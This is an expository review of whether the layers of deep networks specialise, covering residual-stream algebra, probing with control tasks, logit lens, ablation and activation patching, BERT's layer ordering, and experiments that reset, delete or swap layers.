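# Whether the layers of deep networks specialise, and how far their functions can be traced to training data

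## What does it mean to say that a layer has a role?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made up of many smaller functions, called layers, which act on an input one after another. The first layer transforms the input, the next layer transforms the result, and so on until a final step produces an answer, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word of a text. Each layer contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers decide how many layers there are and what operations each one performs, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. In most large networks today the layers also share one design, so layer 12 of an eighty-layer language model has the same design as layer 60.

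Researchers speak of layers as if they had different jobs, saying for example that a model's early layers handle grammar or that its middle layers store facts. Such claims may well be true, but it is often unclear what would make them false, and two people who agree on one can be relying on quite different evidence. A *role* is best understood as whatever a part of a network contributes to the computation, stated so that an experiment could show it to be false. *Specialisation* is then the degree to which the parts of one network have different roles. Judging whether layers specialise therefore requires knowing what a layer does and which experiments test which claims.

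### What a transformer layer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

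Each layer changes the stream twice. Its attention sublayer moves information between positions: several *attention heads* work in parallel, and each head takes something from the vectors at other positions and adds it to the vector at the current one. Its *MLP* sublayer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the two updates are

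$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell))$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer takes it in. Some models run the two sublayers side by side on the same input instead of in turn, which changes little for present purposes.

The plus signs are the important part. A layer does not replace the stream; it adds to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, accordingly define a layer's contribution as the difference $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, which is just the attention output $a_\ell$ plus the MLP output $m_\ell$. For a model with $N$ layers, applying the updates over and over gives

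$$h_N = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

with $h_0$ the vector that the model looks up for the token itself. The final step normalises $h_N$ and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum, as Elhage and colleagues point out, unless some later layer removes it by adding the negative.

Although the layers' contributions are summed, removing one can change the others, because each layer computes its contribution from the stream as the earlier layers left it. If layer 3 adds something different, every later layer may add something different too. A layer can therefore affect the answer directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, through its effect on what later layers add.

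### How training sets the weights

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss at one position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Gradient descent* calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this on one batch of examples after another.

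Let $f_\ell$ be the whole contribution of layer $\ell$ and $\theta_\ell$ its weights. The chain rule of calculus then gives the correction for that layer:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_N}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_N}{\partial h_{N-1}}\right)\cdots\left(I + \frac{\partial f_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}\right)\frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial \theta_\ell}$$

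This is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is how much the layer's contribution changes when its weights change, given the stream it received from the layers below. Each bracket describes how one later layer passes that change on. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the plus sign in the layer equations and passes the change on unaltered, while the other term is the later layer's own response to it. The leftmost factor is how the loss changes as the final stream changes. So the correction to layer 12 on a given example depends on what every other layer is doing at that moment, and all the layers receive their corrections in the same step.

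The training loss depends only on the network's final prediction. It doesn't reward layers for dividing up the work, or require each job to be done within a single layer. If the layers of a trained network do have different roles, nobody assigned those roles, so researchers have to discover them by studying the network.

### Four claims in one phrase

A claim that layer 5 of a language model "specialises in part of speech" (a word's grammatical category, such as noun or verb) could mean any of the following.

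1. *Readability.* An observer can tell from the numbers at layer 5 whether a word is a noun.
2. *Dependence.* The model's output would change, and change in a way that has to do with nouns and verbs, if layer 5 stopped making its contribution.
3. *Position.* Layer 5 has to run where it does. The same weights, moved to another place in the stack, would no longer do the job.
4. *Exclusivity.* Layer 5 marks part of speech and does nothing else, and no other part of the network marks it.

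Exclusivity is closest to the everyday meaning of "specialist", and it requires both that a layer do only one job and that no other layer do that job. A layer might meet only the first condition, doing a single job that five other layers also do, or only the second, being the only layer that does a certain job while doing twenty more. Dependence is evidence of specialisation only if it is selective. If removing a layer ruins every prediction equally, the layer is important, but the result doesn't show what the layer does. Nor does dependence show that a layer must be in its particular position, since later layers might make equally good use of the same contribution if it arrived a little sooner or later.

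Readability does not imply dependence, though that inference is the easiest to make. Suppose layer 5 of an invented twelve-layer model adds a fixed vector $u$ to the stream at every noun, adds $-u$ at every other word, and adds nothing else. Measuring its contribution along $u$ then separates nouns from other words without error. Suppose also, leaving normalisation aside, that every matrix through which layers 6 to 12 and the output step take in the stream sends $u$ to zero. If layer 5 is removed, each later layer still computes exactly what it did before, and the predictions do not change. Readability is therefore perfect and dependence is absent. Exclusivity may even hold, because no other layer does what layer 5 does, although what it does is useless. Training would not necessarily remove the signal, because the gradient of the loss along $u$ is zero and so pushes neither to strengthen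 the signal nor to erase it.

The same result can arise in a more ordinary way. Layer 2 may have marked the nouns, and the mark then stayed in the residual stream. An observer who inspects the whole stream after layer 5 will find the mark there and may wrongly attribute it to layer 5.

If later layers in the example did use $u$, but layer 7 supplied it whenever it was missing, removing layer 5 would again change nothing, even though the predictions would rely on layer 5's signal in every normal run. When removing a layer has no effect, that is good evidence that the model can do without the layer, but weaker evidence that the layer was idle.

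### Probes, the logit lens, ablation and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces on that input. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that predicts parts of speech from the internal vectors of a network that judges the sentiment of a text. Training changes only the probe. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read from the activations, unless the probe has learned the answers itself, as a powerful classifier can by memorising which words are nouns. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score there from its score on the real ones. Checks of this kind cannot show whether the network depends on the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) addresses this question by using data in which the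 property has no bearing on the network's task. A probe that still finds the property has found something the network did not need for that task.

The *logit lens*, which requires no training, applies the model's own output step to the stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, explain that this sets the contributions of all the remaining layers in the sum above to zero. Such readings show how close the stream is, at each depth, to a state from which the final answer could be read. A meaningless reading proves little, because different layers may represent the same feature differently, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls representational drift. In the invented model, the lens would show no trace of part of speech after layer 5,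 where a probe reads it perfectly. Even a clear reading is only an observation, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, class the method as correlational.

*Ablation* removes or neutralises a part of the network and measures the effect. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. For a whole layer, zeroing the contribution is the same as skipping the layer. Csordás and colleagues did this by setting the stream after the layer equal to the stream before it and letting the later layers run on the result. Ablation gives direct evidence about dependence, and a variant that swaps layers instead of deleting them gives evidence about position. Ablation can overstate dependence, because later layers may fail merely because the altered stream is unlike anything in their training. *reward-lens*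 (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, gives this warning about zero ablation in particular. Ablation can also miss a real dependence if there is a backup, like the fallback in layer 7. And since one activation usually carries many pieces of information, ablation does not reveal which of them mattered.

*Activation patching* is more selective, because it copies in an activation from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved version. If the scores shift from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The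 shift cannot come from information about English or the form of the sentence, since the prompts share both. Patching activations from an altered run into the original run tests whether they are necessary for the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the fact, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, yet restoring either one in the altered run recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it.

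A patch tests only the effect of the difference between the chosen prompts. Patching just one direction within a vector can also mislead, an effect that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes as an illusion. Such a patch has an effect only if the direction differs between the two prompts and later parts of the network respond to it. But a direction can meet both conditions by blending one that differs between the prompts and affects nothing, like $u$, with another that affects the output but is unrelated to the difference. Patching along the blend then changes the answer, even though the model never used the blend to compute it. Even a sound patch shows only where in the network a behaviour depends. Barez and colleagues argue that this leaves open how the network computes the behaviour. Explaining that may require identifying a *circuit*, a set of connected components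 that often spans several layers.

### Tracing a role to inputs, or to training data

The question of where a role comes from can mean two things. A component's activation can be written as $a(x;\,\theta(D))$, where $x$ is the current input and $\theta$ is the weights, which depend on the training data $D$ (and on random choices made during training). A researcher can hold the weights fixed and vary $x$ to find which inputs activate the component now, or hold $x$ fixed and consider other versions of $D$ to find which training examples shaped the component.

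The inputs that trigger a component can differ from the training examples that shaped it. Imagine a component that responds to the names of rivers. A sentence about the Danube written this morning will trigger it, though that sentence played no part in its training. Training text about mountains, however, may have shaped it considerably. Early in training, the component might have responded to mountains as well, causing bad predictions, and gradient descent then lowered the weights responsible. Those examples would be the reason it no longer responds to mountains, but a search for the inputs that trigger it would not find them.

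The two questions also take different work to answer. Finding the inputs that trigger a component requires only the finished model and plenty of text. The question about training data concerns how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on other data. The direct way to answer it is to train again without the examples in question, but that usually takes too much compute. Researchers therefore turn to estimates such as *influence functions*, which use gradients to approximate the effect of changing the weight given to one training example. Barez and colleagues describe these methods of *training-data attribution* as linking training examples to the model's behaviour, but this does not link them to a particular layer. Narrowing the link to one layer is hard because, in gradient descent, each example can adjust the weights of every layer at once.

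## Do layers process information in a regular order?

A common view is that the layers of a deep network process simple features first and complex ones later, such as edges before objects in a vision network or grammar before meaning in a language model. Most of the evidence for this view concerns what information researchers can read from each layer's activations or reuse for other tasks.

### Reusing the layers of a vision network

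Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn a similar first layer, whose units respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour, whatever the dataset and training objective. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, so it must depend on the task. Features must therefore change from general to task-specific somewhere between the two. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues set out to measure where this change happens.

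Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network and froze them, so that further training could not change them. They added new layers with random weights on top and trained those on B. If the combined network classified B as well as a network trained on B from the start, they considered the copied layers general, at least for this pair of tasks.

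Accuracy could fall for reasons other than the copied layers having specialised in A, so the researchers ran a control. They copied and froze the first $n$ layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B again. The frozen features must suit the task, since they were learned from it. The original networks classified 62.5% of images correctly. The control matched that figure when $n$ was 1 or 2, but did worse from 3 to 6, especially at 4 and 5, and had nearly recovered at 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to *fragile co-adaptation*, in which neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while training together, and new upper layers could not relearn this adjustment with the lower ones frozen. The loss disappeared when the copied layers were allowed to keep training.

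This control separates the loss caused by broken co-adaptation from the loss caused by specialisation. Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. Most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5, and from specialisation at layers 6 and 7. The loss also depended on the tasks. With seven layers copied, it was about 8 percentage points for the random halves, but 25 when one half held man-made things and the other natural ones.

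Features therefore go from general to specific across the layers, but how specific they are depends on the pair of tasks being compared, and a good part of the apparent specialisation in the middle of the network comes from neighbouring layers depending on each other. The experiment also measures only how useful a layer's features are to new layers trained on top of them, not what the layer contributed to the original network.

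### The classical pipeline in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program tagged parts of speech, another worked out the sentence's grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same sequence in BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

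The researchers froze BERT and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so BERT had to supply any information from the rest of the sentence. They then used two measures to summarise how deep in the network the information for each task was found.

For the *centre of gravity*, the probe takes in a weighted average of all the layers' vectors and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which sum to one, along with the task. The score is the average layer number under those weights:

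$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

For the *expected layer*, they trained a series of probes, with probe $P^{(\ell)}$ having access to layers 0 to $\ell$ only. The improvement from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$, and the score is the average layer number weighted by improvement:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

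Suppose a probe on an invented three-layer model scores 60 with word embeddings alone, 80 when layer 1 is added, 80 again with layer 2, and 90 with layer 3. The improvements are 20, 0 and 10. Weighting each layer's number by its improvement gives an expected layer of $(20 + 0 + 30)/30$, or about 1.7. The 60 points from the embeddings do not count.

Both scores gave the same general sequence. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

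The two scores differed on where in the network this happens. In the 24-layer model, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to easy examples, which a probe can often guess from shallow statistics in early layers, while hard examples take many more layers. The steps also were not cleanly separated. Grammatical information was fairly concentrated, but the weights for some semantic tasks were nearly uniform across the network. Naming the type of an entity fits the sequence badly, since many examples were settled at layer 1 and others much later.

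Individual sentences also broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer model at first labelled "toronto" as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, by layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked", but the label changed from place to organisation (the sports team) only over layers 3 to 7. The word's role in the sentence, supposedly a later step, was settled before its entity type. The pipeline therefore describes averages over a dataset, so it is important to know which examples were averaged.

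### How the choice of examples changes the order

Some examples need more context than others. A probe can label a two-word name from a short stretch of text, but a verb may be a dozen words from its subject. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the earlier findings but suspected that the order partly reflected these distances rather than the nature of the tasks. They grouped the examples for seven tasks by *context length*, the number of words spanned by what the probe had to label, and calculated the expected layer within each group.

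For several tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer was higher for longer examples. The comparison between grammatical dependencies and named entities fits the pipeline account especially poorly. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within every range of lengths, but they come out higher if the dependency examples all span nine words or more and the entity examples span three to five. Someone who saw only those two averages would wrongly conclude that BERT recognises entities first.

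Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths separately for each task. This is a serious objection to treating any one ranking as the order in which BERT works. However, seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so they could produce fewer than 4% of the possible orders, and some pairs of tasks never changed places. Length therefore explains only part of the order, though other differences between the datasets might explain more.

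The broad pattern also appears in other models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and the order again looked less regular when part-of-speech tagging was examined more closely. For newer large language models, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus, but its own geometric measurements only partly confirm that order.

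### What a probe can do without the layer's help

All of these depth scores assume that a layer on which a probe does better holds more of the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed that this assumption can fail badly. Its *control task* is a form of the random-label check in which each distinct word keeps the same label wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be number 17. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its number. Hewitt and Liang call the score on the real task minus the score on the control task *selectivity*.

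ELMo, a language model from before BERT, has two recurrent layers, which read a sentence word by word. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network, or MLP, with 97.3%. On the control task, which gives each word a random label, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. The MLP could learn almost any labelling of words, so its high tagging accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

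They also ran an *untrained-network baseline*, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through recurrent layers with random weights. These layers mix in the surrounding words without having learned how. The results for the linear part-of-speech probe, and for a comparably simple probe that predicts which word each word depends on, were as follows.

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Dependency accuracy |
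|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

Layer 1 scores highest on parts of speech when measured by accuracy, as several earlier studies had concluded, but layer 2 scores highest when measured by selectivity. The random layers come within a point of both layers' accuracy, so most of that accuracy does not depend on what the recurrent layers learned. For dependencies, however, layer 1 beats the random layers by almost ten points. Control experiments therefore leave some evidence for learned structure, but they remove much more of it for some properties than for others, and this can change which layer appears to come first.

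Selectivity can't replace accuracy as a way to establish the order, because the control score depends on the layer as well as on the probe. The same linear probe has a different control accuracy in each row of the table. The control score partly measures how easily the identity of the word can be recovered. Layer 2 may be more selective only because word identity is harder to recover there, which is also the explanation Hewitt and Liang suggest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a different sort of probe, which reached 74.48% on random labels even though other tests suggested that it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. Barez and colleagues rely on that assumption when they take high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes a property.

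A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes did better than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, so position doesn't fully explain their performance. Few claims about the order of layers have been tested so directly against their most likely confound.

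### Rank, compression and general-purpose representations

Another approach measures the shape of the activations instead of using linguistic labels. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of depth use different units of analysis, such as a probe's target, the similarity of two layers, a block of layers or a geometric quantity. Two studies that both report "stages" may therefore have found different ones.

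Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how far each layer's vectors spread out. Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the vectors for the tokens of one prompt, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of their total. The *prompt entropy* is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation between tokens, and high when the variation is spread across many directions. In Pythia, a family of transformers that predict the next token, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, and the dip was deeper in larger models. In BERT, entropy stayed high in every layer.

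They also used each layer's output as an *embedding*, a single vector standing for a whole text, on 32 tasks such as sorting texts into categories or grouping similar ones. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This makes sense if the last layers prepare the model's specific prediction, since much of the information useful for other tasks is irrelevant to it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern from work on multilingual models, where representations in different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through and then diverged.

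Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-item prediction. Their best evidence comes from vision transformers. One trained to predict the next patch of an image had a dip and a mid-depth peak like Pythia's, while the features of four trained in other ways improved steadily up to the last layer. The explanation is incomplete, though. BERT's middle layers also gave better embeddings than its last layer, but without the dip, so compression cannot be the only reason for the middle layers' advantage. One part of the paper describes Mamba, a next-token model that uses a different mechanism in place of attention, as changing sharply in the middle, and another describes it as flatter than Pythia.

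In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead studied how vectors change from one layer to the next. For each layer, they found the matrix that best maps its input vectors to its output vectors, then calculated the matrix's *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions in which it has a substantial effect. In GPT-2, whose twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11, the effective rank was 683, 740 and 728 in the first three layers, fell to 323 at layer 3, then rose with every layer to reach 756 at layer 11. It fell less sharply in the other two next-token models they tested, and stayed high throughout RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

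Fu and colleagues list a role for every layer beside these numbers, such as "Syntax Analysis" for layers 3 and 4 and "Semantic Core" for layers 5 and 6. These roles come from earlier work, including the BERT probing of Tenney and colleagues, and the rank of a matrix doesn't indicate whether a layer deals with syntax. Borrowing them is especially doubtful because the rank measurements themselves suggest that BERT-like models and GPT-2 process text differently.

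The compression also comes partly from the method. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows for nonlinear relationships, effective rank stayed high at every depth. The linear map also fits later layers worse, missing about three and a half times as much of the output at the last layer as at the first. The three phases they propose (and the four-stage account that others base on deleting layers) may be real, but the linear ranks alone are not strong evidence for them.

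### Why readable order is not computed order

Layers still follow a coarse order despite these complications. Early features tend to be general and late ones tied to the training task. Grammatical information tends to become readable before the information needed for coreference, and in many language models the most widely useful representations are somewhere in the middle layers. But we can't assign a fixed step to each layer, because the details change with the examples, the probe and the measure.

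Even if information always became readable in the same order, that would not show that later layers depend on the information that became readable earlier. If parts of speech become readable at layer 3 and coreference at layer 9, layer 9 might use the part-of-speech information, as the coreference programs in the old pipelines did, or it might instead use the words themselves and the distance between them. Tenney and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results.

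A property can also become readable at a different depth from the one where the network computes it. A probe with a hidden layer can combine facts that the network keeps separate, so it may find a property before the network computes it, or one the network never computes. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case in words from company names, such as "Systems". Their MLP probe often mistagged these as plural proper nouns, an error the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun.

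Geometric measures have a related weakness. Skean and colleagues found that the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers were only mildly compressed, and that entropy fell markedly after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. The dip is therefore a property of the accumulated total rather than of any one layer's contribution. To find out whether layer 9 depends on what layer 3 did, a researcher has to intervene in the model, for instance by erasing part-of-speech information between those layers and checking whether the model gets worse at resolving coreference.

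## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Researchers can reset the weights of a layer in a trained network, delete the layer, swap it with a neighbour or run it twice. These changes test how much the network depends on the layer and on its position, but none of them shows what information the layer handles.

### Resetting trained layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested image classifiers by undoing the training of one layer at a time. After training a network, they either reset one layer to its own random starting weights (*re-initialisation*) or gave it fresh random weights from the same distribution (*re-randomisation*). They left the other layers unchanged and measured the error without further training. They called a layer *critical* if the change badly damaged the predictions and *ambient* if it made almost no difference.

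One of their networks had three hidden layers and recognised handwritten digits. Putting fresh random weights in any layer reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing, but restoring a layer's starting weights did serious damage only in the first layer. The later layers had therefore needed hardly any training, but the network still depended on them because the other layers had learned to work with their particular starting weights. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not explain which layers were critical.

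Later layers were also easier to reset in wider networks, and the effect was weaker when the task was harder. So a layer that is critical in one network may be ambient in a wider version of it, or in one trained on an easier task.

In VGG networks, a deeper kind of image classifier, the critical layers were again near the input. In residual networks, whose blocks add to a running total as transformer layers do, the critical blocks were spread throughout. The ambient blocks usually tolerated even fresh random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the running total outweighs what such a block adds. They also cite Veit and colleagues, who found in 2016 that they could delete or reorder some blocks of a trained residual network without losing much accuracy.

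Veit and colleagues interpreted a residual network as a collection of many shallower networks. The idea is easiest to see if each block is a matrix, so that two blocks $F_1$ and $F_2$ turn the input $h_0$ into

$$(I+F_2)(I+F_1)h_0 = h_0 + F_1h_0 + F_2h_0 + F_2F_1h_0$$

The four terms are four paths through the network, one for each way of using or skipping the two blocks. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes only the half that pass through it. Real blocks are not linear, so their outputs do not separate exactly into these terms. The network also keeps working after a deletion only if the remaining paths contribute enough of the output.

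A network may perform almost as well without any one block but much worse without many of them. In a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, re-initialising a single block raised the error rate from 31.74% to 32.42% on average. This average excludes the first block of each stage. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the blocks except those first ones and trained the remaining network, the error rate was 41.50%. On CIFAR10, an easier set of small photographs, the same removal raised the error rate only from 8.54% to 9.23%.

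### Deleting and swapping the layers of language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied similar tests to transformers that predict the next token. The latest version of their paper covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their main comparison of deleting and swapping layers uses four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, but they report benchmark results for all 16.

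To delete a layer, they skipped it and let the residual stream pass on unchanged. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They repeated this along the whole stack without retraining, using a million tokens of varied text each time. They then measured the proportion of positions where the altered and original models ranked the same token first. They also measured the *KL divergence* between the two models' predictions, which is how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

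When a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the top token. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Between the first and last layers, the models tolerated both changes well, and swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer.

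There is a simple reason why swaps might be milder. Let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring layers add, and $h$ the stream that enters the first of them. The three versions of the network then produce

$$\text{normal:}\quad h + f(h) + g(h+f(h))$$

$$\text{first layer deleted:}\quad h + g(h)$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad h + g(h) + f(h+g(h))$$

If neither layer responds to what the other adds, then $g(h+f(h)) = g(h)$ and $f(h+g(h)) = f(h)$. Swapping the two layers then changes nothing, but deleting $f$ still loses $f(h)$. The results are therefore consistent with neighbouring middle layers each adding something useful but making little immediate use of each other's additions. Lad and colleagues think the results suggest that some operations in the network can run in either order, but say this needs more experiments. A swap moves each layer by only one place, so it doesn't show that layer 20 could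 do its work at layer 5.

In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues also compared each moved layer's output with its usual output and with that of the layer it replaced. In part of the first half of each network, a moved MLP's output was closer to the usual output of the MLP it replaced than to its own, which suggests that neighbouring layers there do overlapping work. In the second half, a moved MLP's output changed little and had almost nothing in common with its neighbours' output, which they interpret as specialisation. The attention results were less consistent, as neighbouring outputs became more alike in the later layers of GPT-2 XL but less alike in those of Pythia.

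The first layer's importance is harder to interpret. Lad and colleagues treat the layer as an extension of the embedding, the lookup that gives each token its starting vector, because they say it depends only on the current token. This is true of the first MLP in Pythia models, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, but first-layer attention also uses information from other positions. The collapse shows that the network depends on the first layer, but zero ablation can overstate how much.

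### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues draw on these experiments and several other kinds of evidence to propose that language models work in four stages. In the first, *detokenisation*, the early layers join tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and attention becomes less local with depth. The researchers compared sequences whose last four tokens formed a word, such as "circumnavigate", with sequences where they did not. One attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and its attention pattern was absent when the tokens formed no word. This is fairly direct evidence of detokenisation, but only for one head, not a whole layer.

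The second stage, *feature engineering*, is supposed to build up information about meaning without yet turning it into a prediction. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" in a robbery. The probes were most accurate near the middle of the models, where predictions read with the logit lens were still very uncertain. Both findings are weak evidence. The probes' accuracy stayed below about 65%, when guessing would give 50%, and some of the apparent uncertainty may come from the effect of representational drift on the logit lens.

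In *prediction ensembling*, which starts around the midpoint, the logit lens readings move steadily towards the final answer. *Prediction neurons*, MLP units that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, become common at about the same depth and peak roughly 85% of the way through. The researchers identify them by multiplying a unit's output weights by the model's output matrix. To test whether such units work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 selected neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A group of neurons did better than any single one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The signals can therefore be usefully combined, but the model may not combine them the way the probe does.

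The final stage is *residual sharpening*, in which the last layers remove unlikely candidates. Near the end, *suppression neurons*, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs grow larger. Repeating late layers also made the final prediction more certain, whereas the evidence for the middle stages includes no direct change to the stack of layers.

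The deletion experiment supports only part of this scheme. It distinguishes the first layer and, in some models, the last, but models tolerate the deletion of nearly any middle layer, so the experiment cannot locate the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. The evidence for that boundary comes from probes, logit-lens readings and the weights of individual neurons. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), rightly calls the scheme a hypothesis in its abstract.

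### Which layers can a model do without?

Engineers delete layers, a practice called *depth pruning*, so that a model needs less computation to run. One well-known method, ShortGPT, scores each layer by how similar its output is to its input, on the assumption that layers that barely change their input matter little. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports that ShortGPT could remove up to a quarter of the layers of some models with surprisingly little damage.

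A single ranking of this kind treats redundancy as a fixed property of the trained model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, doubt that it is one. They write the choice of layers as

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|=M} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\, \text{model without the layers in } S)$$

where $M$ is the number of layers to remove, $\mathcal{D}$ is a sample of text and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of error. The best set $S^*$ could in principle change with either the text or the measure. It also cannot be found reliably by adding up the damage from single deletions, since layers can back each other up.

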